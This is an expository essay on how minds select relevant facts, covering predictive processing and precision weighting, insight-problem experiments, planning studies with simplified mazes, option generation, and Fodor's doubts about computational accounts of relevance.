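The commuter could decide how much to trust records from a few rainy Tuesdays by checking which records best predicted other journeys. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain constantly does something similar. It predicts sensory input, measures the error, and then either revises its model of the world or acts to reduce the error. In 2022 Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke proposed that this process could carry out relevance realization if the brain gives each error the right weight.

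### Predicting and correcting

Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, illustrates the process with an example from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. A listener hears a sound and first guesses that it comes from due north. The mismatch between that guess and the signals from the ears is a prediction error. The brain adjusts the guess until it settles on north-east, where little error remains. The listener can also walk towards the sound to hear it better. Action can also make a prediction come true. On this theory, someone who wants coffee predicts having a cup in hand and moves until the prediction is correct. Theorists call this account of action "active inference".

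The idea appeals to people working on the relevance problem because a brain that processes only errors can ignore whatever goes as expected. As long as the walls keep their colour, no error arises, so Dennett's robot R1D1 would not have needed to prove anything about them.

Some errors deserve more trust than others. *Metacognitive Feelings* compares a clear road by day with a foggy road at night, when a surprising sight is more likely to be mere noise. The theory therefore weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the signal. Combining a prior expectation with an observation gives

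estimate = (prior precision × prior + observation precision × observation) / (prior precision + observation precision).

Suppose a driver expects a straight road, meaning a bend of 0, with a precision of 4. The road then appears to bend by 10. In fog, this observation has a precision of only 1, so the driver estimates a bend of (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2 and hardly turns the wheel. On a clear day, the observation might have a precision of 16, so the estimate is (4 × 0 + 16 × 10) / 20 = 8. The prediction error is 10 in both cases, but its weight is 0.2 in fog and 0.8 on a clear day.

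Many defenders of the theory identify attention with this weighting. According to *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain*, a sudden flash is hard to ignore because people learn over a lifetime that strong signals are usually reliable, and so give them more weight. They can also learn to give a distracting signal less weight when it appears predictably during a task.

### Trade-offs in the weights

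No single weight suits every situation. Suppose a quantity has long been 0 and then jumps to 10, and each observation of it has noise with variance 1. One agent always moves its estimate by 0.2 of the latest prediction error, and another by 0.8.

| Weight on each error | Average estimate one observation after the jump | After three observations | Variance of the estimate when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
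| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 0.67 |

An agent that gives little weight to prediction errors has steadier estimates in a stable world, while one that gives them more weight catches up faster after a change. An agent that can tell how changeable its surroundings are can do better than either by adjusting the weight.

Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke connect such adjustments to the trade-offs of relevance realization. According to Reynolds, they start from the conflict between efficiency and resilience and derive from it much the same three trade-offs as the 2012 paper. The host of *Exploring the Mind*, an Active Inference Institute interview with Vervaeke, sums up their thesis by saying that trade-offs in precision weighting are central to our ability to ignore things intelligently. For example, a high weight on new errors keeps an agent close to the details of the present case,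 while a low weight leaves it relying on generalisations from the past.

Vervaeke also argues in the interview that prediction needs relevance realization, because combinatorial explosion gets worse the further ahead an agent tries to anticipate.

The proposal makes the theory of relevance realization more exact, because precision has a definition and researchers can calculate the best weight. But it gives little support to opponent processing, because a single formula balances the prior and the error, as it did the commuter's two averages.

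### How fast errors fall

Andersen and colleagues also propose that feelings help set the weights. Miller, the philosopher Andy Clark and others had already suggested that feelings depend on error dynamics, meaning how fast prediction errors are falling compared with how fast the agent expected them to fall. Suppose a pianist makes 20 mistakes in a new piece and expects to make two fewer on each attempt. If she makes 15 on the second attempt, she feels good. If she then makes 14 on the third, she may be disappointed, even though it is her best result so far. On this view, the good feeling signals that the current approach deserves more confidence, and the disappointment that it may be time to try another.

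This helps with an old puzzle about predictive processing. If agents only wanted to avoid prediction errors, they should sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. An agent that also responds to how fast its errors are falling has a reason to leave, because they are not falling there. It has the same reason to abandon a task it has mastered or one that is hopelessly difficult. It can measure its progress without judging what is relevant, so this part of the account does not need a homunculus to make that judgment.

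An agent can make rapid progress at something pointless, such as a video game on the night before an exam. Rapid progress can also continue until disaster strikes. When Dennett's robot R1 pulled out the wagon, everything it was tracking went as planned until the bomb exploded.

### Predicting the results of a plan

Dennett's robot R1 could save its battery only by predicting an error before it happened, so some defenders of predictive processing build their solution to the relevance problem in stages. They begin with prior probabilities, which let an agent ignore what hardly ever happens. They accept that priors aren't enough, because the robot could be almost certain both that the room would contain no elephants and that the bomb would stay on the wagon, but only the bomb mattered. They then add prediction errors and their precision, which direct the agent to signals that are both unexpected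 and reliable. Finally, they add active inference, which lets the agent compare actions by their predicted consequences.

In active inference, a plan scores well if its expected results are close to those the agent prefers and if it would reduce the agent's uncertainty. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents this as an effective solution to the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploration no longer needs a special bonus. If R1's model included the fact that loads move with wagons, the robot could predict that its plan would leave the bomb beside the battery, and reject the plan.

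An observation can reduce uncertainty without being relevant, however. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. In the earlier umbrella example, the forecast removes about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about rain on average, while looking at the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. If the agent's model includes the coin, looking at it gets a higher score for reducing uncertainty, and only the agent's preference for a good day out favours checking the forecast.

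### Who chose the variables?

The calculations depend on a model that already contains the right variables and connections. Suppose R1's model includes the positions of the wagon and the bomb but no link between them. When the robot considers pulling the wagon, its model predicts that the bomb will stay where it is. Raising the precision of either position would not create the missing link.

Reynolds makes a similar point with Sherlock Holmes. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Once the snake is a suspect, the rules of probability determine how well it explains the evidence compared with the others, but they don't determine how it became a suspect. Philosophers call the creation of such hypotheses abduction, and Reynolds argues that supporters of predictive processing have equated it with updating probabilities without showing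 that the two are the same.

Reynolds has a related complaint about the 2022 proposal. An agent that switches from exploiting to exploring usually has many unfamiliar things to try, and the trade-offs don't generate or choose among these options. He worries that precision weighting then becomes a "magic modulator", credited with whatever the agent needs to do.

Some supporters acknowledge this gap. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* says that the theory doesn't specify which representations underlie highly intelligent behaviour. Reynolds also quotes Clark's modest claim that choosing the next action is no harder with the resources of predictive processing than with traditional ones. This may be true, but R2D1 couldn't choose its next action with traditional resources.

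### Reliable or relevant?

A signal can be reliable without mattering to anyone. *Memory formation as selection* distinguishes precision, the estimated reliability of a signal, from salience, its significance to the system. In *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, Ransom and Fazelpour use the example of someone who looks at a yard every time they walk past, even though an unfriendly Doberman is outside there only one day in twenty.

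Hohwy replied that if the dog came out exactly every twentieth day, the walker could ignore the yard on the other 19. The walker keeps looking because the dog's appearances are hard to predict. That is part of the answer, but a harmless cat might come out just as rarely and unpredictably. Suppose looking takes 1 unit of effort and prevents a shock equal to 50 units from the dog, or 5 from the cat. If each animal has a one-in-20 chance of appearing, looking for the dog saves 2.5 units on average, so it is worth the effort. Looking for the cat saves only 0.25, so it isn't. The animals differ in how bad a mistake would be, not in how reliable the evidence is.

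Hohwy's better reply is that agents learn these costs too. In active inference, preferences take the form of expectations, so a walker who prefers not to be startled expects not to be. Parvizi-Wayne, in *How preferences enslave attention*, argues that an agent's deepest preferences, such as keeping its body in a healthy state, can override its current task. This explains the difference between the dog and the cat, but only by adding preferences to precision, which brings the account close to the decision-theoretic definition of relevance. The simpler claim that relevance *is* precision weighting therefore fails. *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020) raises a stronger objection. It argues that things associated with reward or punishment can capture attention even when people expect the signal to be imprecise, and that predictive processing cannot accommodate this.

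Ransom and Fazelpour also ask how people find lost keys. If the brain tests the hypothesis "these are my keys" on everything in the room, the largest errors come from everything that isn't the keys, and a high weight on those errors would draw attention to the wrong objects. Hohwy answers that the weights have to add up to one, so a higher weight on key-like features means a lower weight on the rest. He suggests that looking for Waldo in a crowded picture is so tiring because it takes effort to suppress the other errors. This seems to describe searching well, but people raise the weight on key-like features because they want their keys, and as Fazelpour pointed out in the discussion, whether information is relevant to a task often has nothing to do with how noisy it is.

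Adding preferences also makes the theory harder to test. In the road example, a theorist who can choose the precisions after seeing the estimate can account for any estimate between 0 and 10. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, conclude that predictive processing is a universal modelling tool that researchers can adjust without limit, not a unifying theory. Researchers can limit that freedom by varying a signal's noise separately from the consequences of missing it, and predicting in advance how each will affect attention.

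### Where the weights come from

The driver can give the sight of a bend the right weight only after estimating how reliable it is. *Consciousness in active inference* describes precision as "something that itself has to be inferred". In principle, an agent can do this with ordinary statistics, by recording its past errors and calculating their variance, but it has to decide which past occasions to include.

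Suppose a driver's judgments of distance have an error variance of 1 in clear weather and 16 in fog. The correct precisions are then 1 and about 0.06. If the driver pools equal numbers of clear and foggy trips, the variance is 8.5 and the precision is about 0.12, which is far too low for clear weather and almost twice the correct value for fog. The driver needs to sort the trips by weather rather than by the day of the week or the music on the radio. The commuter had the same problem with the rainy Tuesdays.

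Defenders reply that the brain's model has many levels, and that a higher level can learn to recognise fog and adjust the weights below it. The higher level also needs expectations, but these don't have to depend on ever higher levels if some are inherited. Animals may have evolved expectations about body temperature, food and danger, and their bodies limit what they can do and so what they need to predict. Adam Linson, Clark and two colleagues argued in 2018 that layers of such expectations deal with the problem of relevance.

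Vervaeke suggests in the interview that inheritance may not be enough, because evolution can build in only what stays important for many generations, whereas relevance changes from moment to moment. If someone mentions your left big toe, it becomes relevant at once. A defender of inherited priors could answer that evolution only had to give people a tendency to attend to what others say. Priors this general can do a lot, but an agent still has to learn how they apply to wagons and bombs.

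The most promising reply is that an agent can learn the structure of its model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of unknowns: states, parameters and structure. For R1, the bomb's location is a state, the chance that a load falls off a moving wagon is a parameter, and the structure includes whether a load's position depends on the wagon's at all. The paper extends active inference so that agents seek the observations that would best distinguish between possible structures.

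R1 could have practised with a box on the wagon. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that load and wagon are linked. With a link, the box has a 95% chance of moving when the wagon does, and without one it has a 5% chance. If the robot pulls the wagon once and the box moves, the probability of a link rises to 95%. The robot could then predict what would happen to the bomb, although nobody had labelled the bomb's position as relevant.

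In this example, though, the robot had only two structures to compare. Ten variables can form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be linked, there are 2⁴⁵ possible structures, or about 35 trillion. No agent can test them all, so it needs some way to find a few good candidates. Persistent errors can help by showing where a model fails. A driver who keeps misjudging distances on some mornings learns that their model of those mornings is wrong, but still has to think of the fog. *What active inference still can't do* raises doubts even about a recent active inference account presented as solving the relevance problem. An agent that can practise with harmless loads can learn structure that makes good candidates much easier to find. There is still no explanation of how an agent finds the right candidate in a new situation where its first mistake would destroy it.

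## What experiments show about how people select what to consider

A robot whose model lacks the link between a load and its wagon has to think of that link before it can use it. Since about 1930, psychologists have studied how people take this kind of step, mainly by using insight problems, which are puzzles that most people first frame in a way that keeps them from the solution. Vervaeke and his co-authors see these puzzles as evidence that people often fail because of how they frame a problem, not because they search too little. Researchers with other theories in mind have since run experiments on planning and choice that measure more directly which facts people consider.

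### Nine dots and four lines

In one puzzle, people try to join nine dots, arranged in three rows of three to form a square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5% manage it without help. If the dots are numbered like a telephone keypad, one solution starts at dot 1 and passes through 2 and 3 to a point one space outside the square. The second line runs diagonally down through 6 and 8 to a point one space below dot 7. The third goes up through 7 and 4 to dot 1, and the last goes diagonally through 5 to 9.

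In the nine-dot problem, people try to connect a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that they would have to go outside the square formed by the dots. People then drew lines outside it, but only about a fifth to a quarter of them found the solution. This suggests that the problem is hard for more reasons than the one given by the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group what they see. They thought that the dots look so much like a square that people don't consider drawing outside it.

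Vervaeke uses this result in his lectures to argue that knowing a fact is not the same as seeing a problem in the right way. The result does show that the missing fact wasn't enough. But the hint was also weak, since it left open which of the many places outside the square to turn at.

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed in 2001 that people fail the nine-dot problem because of how they search. In their model, a solver chooses each line to cross off as many dots as possible and checks whether the remaining lines can cover the remaining dots. Covering nine dots with four lines requires an average of 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top crosses off three, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two per line. A line down the right side crosses off two more, and a line back along the bottom another two. Each of these lines passes the check, but dots 4 and 5 remain,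 and no straight line from dot 7, where the third line ended, passes through both.

This solver gets no warning until the last line. Someone who starts with the diagonal through 1, 5 and 9 and then goes up through 6 and 3 gets one earlier, because four dots remain for two lines and no line from dot 3 crosses off more than one of them. The solver then has a reason to try something different, such as extending the second line past dot 3 to a point where the next line can pass through both 2 and 4. MacGregor and colleagues therefore predicted that people would benefit more from seeing a correct first line that stays inside the square than from seeing one that leaves it. Their experiments confirmed this, although the Gestalt explanation implies that the line leaving the square should have been the better clue.

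After three experiments, Trina Kershaw and Stellan Ohlsson argued in 2004 that the nine-dot puzzle's difficulty comes from how people see the dots, what they already know about such puzzles, and how much they have to work out. One obstacle is turning in empty space, which the standard puzzle requires twice. In MacGregor and colleagues' experiments, within four attempts, 88% of people solved a variant in which every turn falls on a dot, compared with 27% for a variant with one turn in empty space.

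A combination of several difficulties would explain why a single hint helps so little. If there were three, and 30% of people overcame each one independently of the others, 2.7% would solve the puzzle. A hint that completely removed one difficulty would raise this to only 9%, and removing two would raise it to 30%.

So the failure of Weisberg and Alba's hint fits relevance realization, but it fits these accounts equally well, and MacGregor's model has the advantage of predicting which hints will help. The model also satisfies Vervaeke's restriction on explanations, because a solver can count dots without judging what is relevant. However, a solver who falls behind learns only that they should try something else, not that they could turn in empty space.

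### Noticing the colours

The chessboard puzzle is better for studying where a new framing comes from, because the solver needs one particular idea, that the colours of the squares can be used to prove that the dominoes cannot cover the board. One student spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages with notes without solving it.

According to *What makes an insight problem?* (2004), psychologists who treat thinking as information processing had made little progress in explaining insight. It cites Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's 1990 work on this puzzle as an exception. Kaplan and Simon gave people four versions of the board. One had blank squares, one had the usual colours, and the other two had alternating words on the squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The same proof works for all four, but people with the blank board have to invent the two kinds of square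 themselves.

People given the board marked "bread" and "butter" took about half as long as those given the blank one, and the other two groups fell in between. Chessboards always have colours, so a solver can easily take them for decoration. Words are unusual on a chessboard, so a solver is more likely to suspect that they are there for a reason.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a new way of representing the problem, much as they search for moves, and that they need some way to narrow this search too. One good method is to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. For example, the two squares left over after someone places 30 dominoes on the board always have the same colour. A solver who looks for such regularities doesn't have to consider every fact about chessboards.

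This is a more specific answer to the relevance problem than the general contrast between efficiency and resilience. But it's incomplete, because much else stays the same between attempts, including the size of the board and the table it stands on. The words probably helped by making one regularity easier to notice. Past experience can do the same. In a 2019 study, chess players solved the puzzle more often than other people did, but reported a weaker feeling of sudden discovery.

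Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, suggest that people get past an impasse and find a new framing by dropping an assumption about the solution, or by taking apart something they had seen as a unit. They tested this with false equations made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one match. In IV = III + III, it's enough to move the I to the other side of the V. XI = III + III is harder, because the solver has to break up the X and turn it into a V.

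This theory and MacGregor's model make different predictions for some puzzles. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* (2003) applied both to a new puzzle and found some support for each, but the effects of changing the puzzle fit the theory of changing representations better. That result fits Vervaeke's emphasis on framing. But Knoblich and colleagues explain the change of framing through particular assumptions and units, without appealing to a balance between opposed processes.

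### Signs of a coming discovery

Vervaeke and his co-authors cite another group of experiments to support the idea that a new framing emerges through self-organisation. Stephen and Dixon (2008), in *The Self-Organization of Insight*, argue that accounts based on symbols cannot explain insight, and that a new idea forms roughly as a physical system moves from one stable pattern to another. The system becomes more disorderly as the old pattern breaks down, then more orderly as the new one takes hold. If thinking works like this, disorder in people's behaviour should rise and then fall just before a discovery.

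In 2009 Stephen, Dixon and two colleagues looked for this pattern in 33 students. After some practice, each student worked through 32 problems in a computer game. Each problem showed a still picture of connected gears, and the student had to predict which way the last gear would turn. At first the students traced the push from gear to gear, or noted that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. They were right 84% of the time. Then 22 of them discovered a shortcut: the last gear turns the same way as the first if the chain has an odd number of gears, and the opposite way if it has an even number.

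A camera recorded where each student was looking 60 times a second. The researchers searched these records for stretches in which the eyes repeated an earlier pattern of movement, and measured how varied the lengths of the stretches were:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the proportion of stretches with a given length. If all the stretches are equally long, the entropy is 0. If there are three stretches and each has a different length, it is about 1.58.

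Over the six problems before a discovery, entropy rose and fell more steeply than before other problems. The difference was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p ≈ 0.03). Response times, accuracy, and the number of times the eyes came to rest did not predict the discovery. A related measure, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones, also rose and fell in the students who found the shortcut, but not in the others.

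In an earlier experiment on gears, Stephen, Dixon and a third researcher added disorder to the task. *All the Right Noises* recounts that half of the participants saw every problem in the same place on the screen, while for the others the position changed at random. Both groups eventually found a shortcut, but the second group found it faster. This is stronger evidence that disorder contributes to discovery, because the researchers controlled the disorder instead of only measuring it.

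But eye movements could become disorderly for more ordinary reasons. A student who is tired of tracing gears and starts looking for a shortcut will probably look around less regularly, then more regularly once a promising idea turns up. Self-organising criticality also requires a system to keep itself near a critical point, and a system can pass through one without doing that. So these results suggest that a reorganisation was under way, but they don't establish what kind of process produced it.

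Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, found a similar pattern in much harder work. Mathematicians' shifts of attention became less predictable before a sudden insight. The researchers filmed them at blackboards in their own departments, proving statements from an American university competition in which the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. In 14 sessions, the mathematicians shifted their attention between parts of the board 4,653 times and announced 27 insights, with remarks such as "Oh I see!" The researchers measured how surprising each shift was as −log₂ of its probability, given what the person had recently been doing, so a shift with a probability of one half scores 1 and one with a probability of one sixteenth scores 4.

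Scientific American raised two possible explanations. An idea that was already forming may have led the mathematicians to connect distant parts of the board, in which case they had begun selecting relevant facts before their eye and hand movements showed it. Or frustration may have led them to look more widely until they found something, in which case the wider search helped them select the relevant facts.

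Tabatabaeian and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that looks a good deal like opponent processing. A person's understanding, U, runs from 0 for complete misconception to 1 for perfect understanding, and changes at the rate

dU/dt = γ × I − F.

Here I is the push towards new ideas, F is the pull of the old one, and γ sets their relative strength. When γ is low, a confused person stays confused. As γ rises, U fluctuates more, and once γ passes 0.26, the confused state becomes unstable and U jumps towards 1.

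The model shows how a gradual change can produce a sudden one, with signs beforehand. But its designers raise γ themselves and place the correct idea at the far end of the scale, so a person who leaves the old idea can only move to the correct one. They say they don't intend the model as a realistic account of the mind. Real mathematicians also abandon one bad idea for another, and disorder might well rise before that too.

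Framing can also change gradually. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (2019) combined eye tracking with people's reports of their "Aha!" experiences, and found that attention to the crucial parts of a problem often grew gradually before the solution. This would be hard to reconcile with a theory on which framing always changes suddenly. It is compatible with relevance realization, since the balance that theory describes can shift slowly or quickly, but for the same reason it doesn't support the theory.

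### Planning with a simplified map

Insight problems show what happens when people leave out something important. To find out whether people usually leave out the right things, researchers need a task in which they can calculate what is worth including. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) designed such a task using mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*.

Standard theories of planning assume that a person represents the whole problem and then saves effort by examining only some of the possible moves. Ho and colleagues proposed that people first simplify the problem itself. They call the simplified version a construal, and define its value as

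VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

In this formula, c is the set of obstacles in the construal, and π_c is the best plan for someone who believes those are the only obstacles. U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real maze, with all its obstacles. C(c) is the effort of thinking about the construal, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of obstacles in it. VOR stands for "value of representation".

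Suppose a walker going home could consider three facts: a bridge on the shortest route is closed, there are roadworks on the next shortest route, and a tree has fallen in a park that the walker has no reason to cross. Each minute of walking and each fact considered adds 1 to a total that the walker wants to keep low. The quickest detour from the closed bridge avoids the roadworks.

| Facts considered | Minutes of walking | Cost of thinking | Value |
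|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Bridge | 24 | 1 | −25 |
| Roadworks | 30 | 1 | −31 |
| Tree | 30 | 1 | −31 |
| Bridge and roadworks | 18 | 2 | −20 |
| Bridge and tree | 24 | 2 | −26 |
| Roadworks and tree | 30 | 2 | −32 |
| All three | 18 | 3 | −21 |

The walker does best to consider the bridge and the roadworks and ignore the tree. The roadworks are worth considering only together with the bridge, because a walker who heads for the bridge never reaches them. The formula therefore accounts for facts that matter only in combination. It also joins the decision-theoretic definition of relevance with the effort that Wilson and Sperber added.

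In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people who moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After every maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers rescaled these ratings from 0 to 1 and compared them with the probability that the model would include the obstacle. When that probability was one standard deviation higher, the average rating was about 0.13 higher. The result also held for 162 people in a version where the obstacles disappeared at the first step, so they had to plan the whole route in advance.

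To test whether people simply remember whatever is close to their path, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. They analysed data from 156 people. Half rated their awareness of the obstacles as before, and the other half saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one they thought it had occupied. The model predicted the first group's awareness ratings and the second group's accuracy and confidence.

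Two control groups did not have to plan. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had chosen. Their memories explained part of what the planners remembered, but the model explained more.

In another version, the obstacles were invisible until people moved the mouse over them. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at each, both for the 167 people given the original mazes and for the 179 given the specially designed ones.

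Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including two kinds of search and various distances. In each of nine sets of measurements, leaving out their model worsened the fit more than leaving out any other predictor, or all but one. Distance from the path was a strong competing predictor. In the first experiment, leaving it out worsened the fit about twice as much as leaving out the model. But in the four mazes designed to separate the two explanations, the model mattered far more than distance did.

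These experiments give good support to a claim that Vervaeke shares with Ho and colleagues, that people select what to represent as part of planning and tend to select what makes a difference to the plan. They give no particular support to opponent processing, because the formula weighs a single benefit against a single drawback. The mazes are also small worlds, in which the researchers had already decided that obstacles were the things to consider and had coloured them blue.

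### Finding the best map without drawing them all

Using this formula as an explanation invites an obvious objection. To find the best construal, Ho and colleagues' program worked out a plan for every possible construal and tested each plan in the complete maze. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷, or 128, construals, and with 20 there are more than a million. A mind that worked this way would do far more thinking than one that simply planned with all the obstacles, and, like Dennett's robot R2D1, it would have to consider each irrelevant obstacle in order to leave it out.

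Ho and colleagues answer that they leave the question of how people find good construals to later research. They calculated what an ideal planner with limited resources would represent, then asked whether people come close to it. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and biologists do something similar when they calculate the best wing shape before asking how a wing develops. But the study therefore describes successful selection without explaining how people achieve it.

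A method that takes less computation might work in many cases. The walker could start by planning the shortest route, imagine following it, and notice the closed bridge. The next plan would run into the roadworks, and the one after that would be clear. The walker would have considered two facts and never thought about the tree. The two search programs that Ho and colleagues tested also come across obstacles while exploring promising routes, but people's attention followed the ideal construals in ways that neither program explained. A better method of this type could still come closer to explaining people's attention.

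It would have limits, because facts can matter only in combination. Suppose that walking into the roadworks made the journey 30 minutes long instead of 24. Considering the bridge alone would then be worth −31, slightly worse than considering nothing. A planner that kept each new fact only if it immediately improved the result would drop the bridge and never discover that considering it together with the roadworks is worth −20. The method also depends on geography. A planner knows where to look because whatever blocks a route lies somewhere along it. But the robot R1 could have imagined every metre of the wagon's path to the door without thinking about what was on the wagon.

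In 2025 Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming studied how visual attention affects the maps that people form. They found that closeness in space influences which parts of a maze people can use in planning. People formed useful simplified maps more easily when the important obstacles lay where attention naturally falls, such as together on one side, though the strength of this effect varied a good deal from person to person. Closeness is a typical proxy for relevance. It takes almost no effort to use and often works, but it misleads people when something far away matters.

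### Options that come to mind

People in a maze can see the things they might consider, but someone deciding what to cook or whom to ask for help first has to think of the options, and there may be thousands. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, argue that people can plan efficiently by thinking carefully about only a few options, provided those come to mind because they have generally been good.

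A calculation shows how much work this could save. Suppose a person has 100 options whose present values follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 100 is typically worth about 75. If the person examines five at random and takes the best, they get about 62. Now suppose the person also remembers each option's value from past situations, and these remembered values have a correlation of 0.7 with the present ones. If they examine only the five with the highest remembered values and take the best, they get about 73, nearly as much as they would get by examining all 100.

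Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested whether people do this in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, published in 2021 as *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*. They separated an option's usual value from its value for the current task. Options that had been valuable in the past came to mind more readily, even when their past value was irrelevant to the task. People then chose among the options they had thought of based on what the task required. For example, someone planning dinner after a dental operation might think of steak first because it's a favourite, then reject it because it needs chewing.

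The remembered value is "cached", which means the mind stores the result of past experience instead of working it out again. This partly answers the problem that R2D1 couldn't solve. A person who has stored a value for each option doesn't have to inspect the poor ones, because they are less likely to come to mind.

What comes to mind depends on how common something is as well as on its value. In 2020 Adam Bear and colleagues reported three experiments on what people think of when they have no particular goal. For example, people gave the first number that came to mind for how many hours someone watches television in a day. The answers tended to fall between what people considered average and what they considered ideal. In one experiment the researchers controlled how common and how good each number was, and how often a number came to mind roughly followed the product of the two.

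For example, suppose that people watch television for one, two or three hours with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that these amounts get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for how good they are. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing these by their total of 0.30 gives the probabilities that each amount comes to mind, which are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The average amount that comes to mind is then 1.7 hours, compared with the 2.1 hours people actually watch on average. An amount seldom comes to mind if it is ideal but almost unheard of, or common but bad.

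Vervaeke could compare this division between generating options and choosing among them to variation and selection in evolution, but only loosely, since options don't come to mind at random. Both stages favour good options and differ mainly in how closely each fits the present situation. The findings are closer to Holland's classifier systems, in which past success determines which rules get a chance to act.

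Stored values also help least in new situations, where the relevance problem is hardest, because a person may not know whether past values are a good guide. If past and present values had a correlation of −0.7 in the earlier calculation, the best of the five remembered options would be worth only about 45, less than an option picked at random. The experiments also concern actions more than facts about them. R1 thought of a good option, pulling the wagon out, but it also needed to think of the bomb, and a high stored value for wagon-pulling would not have helped with that.

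### When the map may change

Ormerod and Ross, in *Process or Phenomenology*, describe theories of creative thinking as attempts to capture the effects of memory, purpose and place. In these experiments, memory supplies familiar options, the purpose of a journey determines which obstacles matter, and words on a chessboard can draw attention to what a solver has missed. Relevance realization can accommodate all three effects, but so can any theory on which people learn from experience and save effort. None of the experiments was designed to test relevance realization's more distinctive claim, that people balance efficiency against resilience.

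We could begin with the walker's journey. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the third route will close while the walker is on it. If it closed, the park would look like the best way home, and a walker who hadn't thought about the fallen tree would lose 15 minutes. Considering the tree in advance takes 1 minute and saves 1.5 minutes on average. A walker in changeable surroundings should therefore keep in mind some facts that don't affect the current plan. If people did this more as closures became more likely, supporters of relevance realization could say that people had moved towards resilience.

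Ho and colleagues could explain the same result by including possible closures when they calculate how well a plan turns out. Testing people under time pressure wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either. If hurrying raised the effort of considering each fact from 1 to 2, the formula would also predict that the walker drops the tree and keeps the bridge and the roadworks. To show that a separate process maintains resilience, researchers would need to change how many spare facts people keep in mind without changing the effort of considering them or how likely people are to need them.

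## Whether selecting relevant facts is a computation

The ideal planner in the maze study is a computer program, and it predicts fairly well which obstacles people notice. But the researchers had already chosen obstacles as the things to consider. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a program could pick out relevant facts without such help, because in ordinary thinking any fact could be relevant. Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can fully capture even what a bacterium does. If they are right, a better program could have helped Dennett's robot R1 only to a limited extent.

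### Facts from anywhere

Fodor helped found the view that thinking is a computation over symbols. On this view, a belief is like a sentence in the head, and mental processes respond only to its form. A child doing long multiplication similarly follows rules about numerals without having to think about what numbers are. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that this account suits perception, where each process draws on a limited stock of information. He was far more doubtful that it suits the processes that settle what a person believes.

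Schneider's *The Central System as a Computational Engine* traces this doubt to two features of belief. One is that belief is what Fodor called "isotropic", meaning that anything a person believes may turn out to bear on anything else. Even botany can bear on astronomy. In 2012 researchers reported a jump in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedar rings from 774 and 775, which probably came from an extreme solar storm.

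He also called belief "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because some qualities of a belief depend on the whole system of beliefs it belongs to. Suppose the kitchen lamp goes out. A failed bulb explains this as simply as a power cut does. If the fridge has also gone silent, the power cut is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for both events with one cause. The sentence "there is a power cut" has the same form in both cases.

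Fodor concluded that computation is probably too local to explain how people select relevant facts. *Holism Without Tears* quotes his pessimistic law that "the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it".

The argument from simplicity fails, because a program can respond to the form of all its stored sentences together. Schneider points out that adding the same premise may produce a contradiction in one argument but not in another. A program can detect the difference from the form of the sentences and the rules of logic. Schneider also describes a chess program that must pick the simpler of two stored plans after its opponent's first move. How that move affects each plan depends on the rest of the plan, but nobody doubts that the program is computing.

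Isotropy raises a problem of computing time. At a million comparisons a second, a computer could compare a new belief with a million stored ones in one second. Comparing every pair of stored beliefs would take almost six days, and checking all larger combinations would take too long to be feasible. Schneider treats this as an empirical puzzle and looks for a solution in global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to make their information available to all the others. This avoids a search through one long list, but it works only if the strength of each signal is a good proxy for relevance.

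Fodor may also have set the standard too high. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker objects that Fodor modelled everyday reasoning on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. It took many botanists, physicists and astronomers to connect cedar trees with solar storms, and most people would never make that connection. Deise (2008) similarly argues that Fodor relied on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy. People clearly miss some relevant facts, so a computational theory has to explain why they find as many as they do rather than how they find them all.

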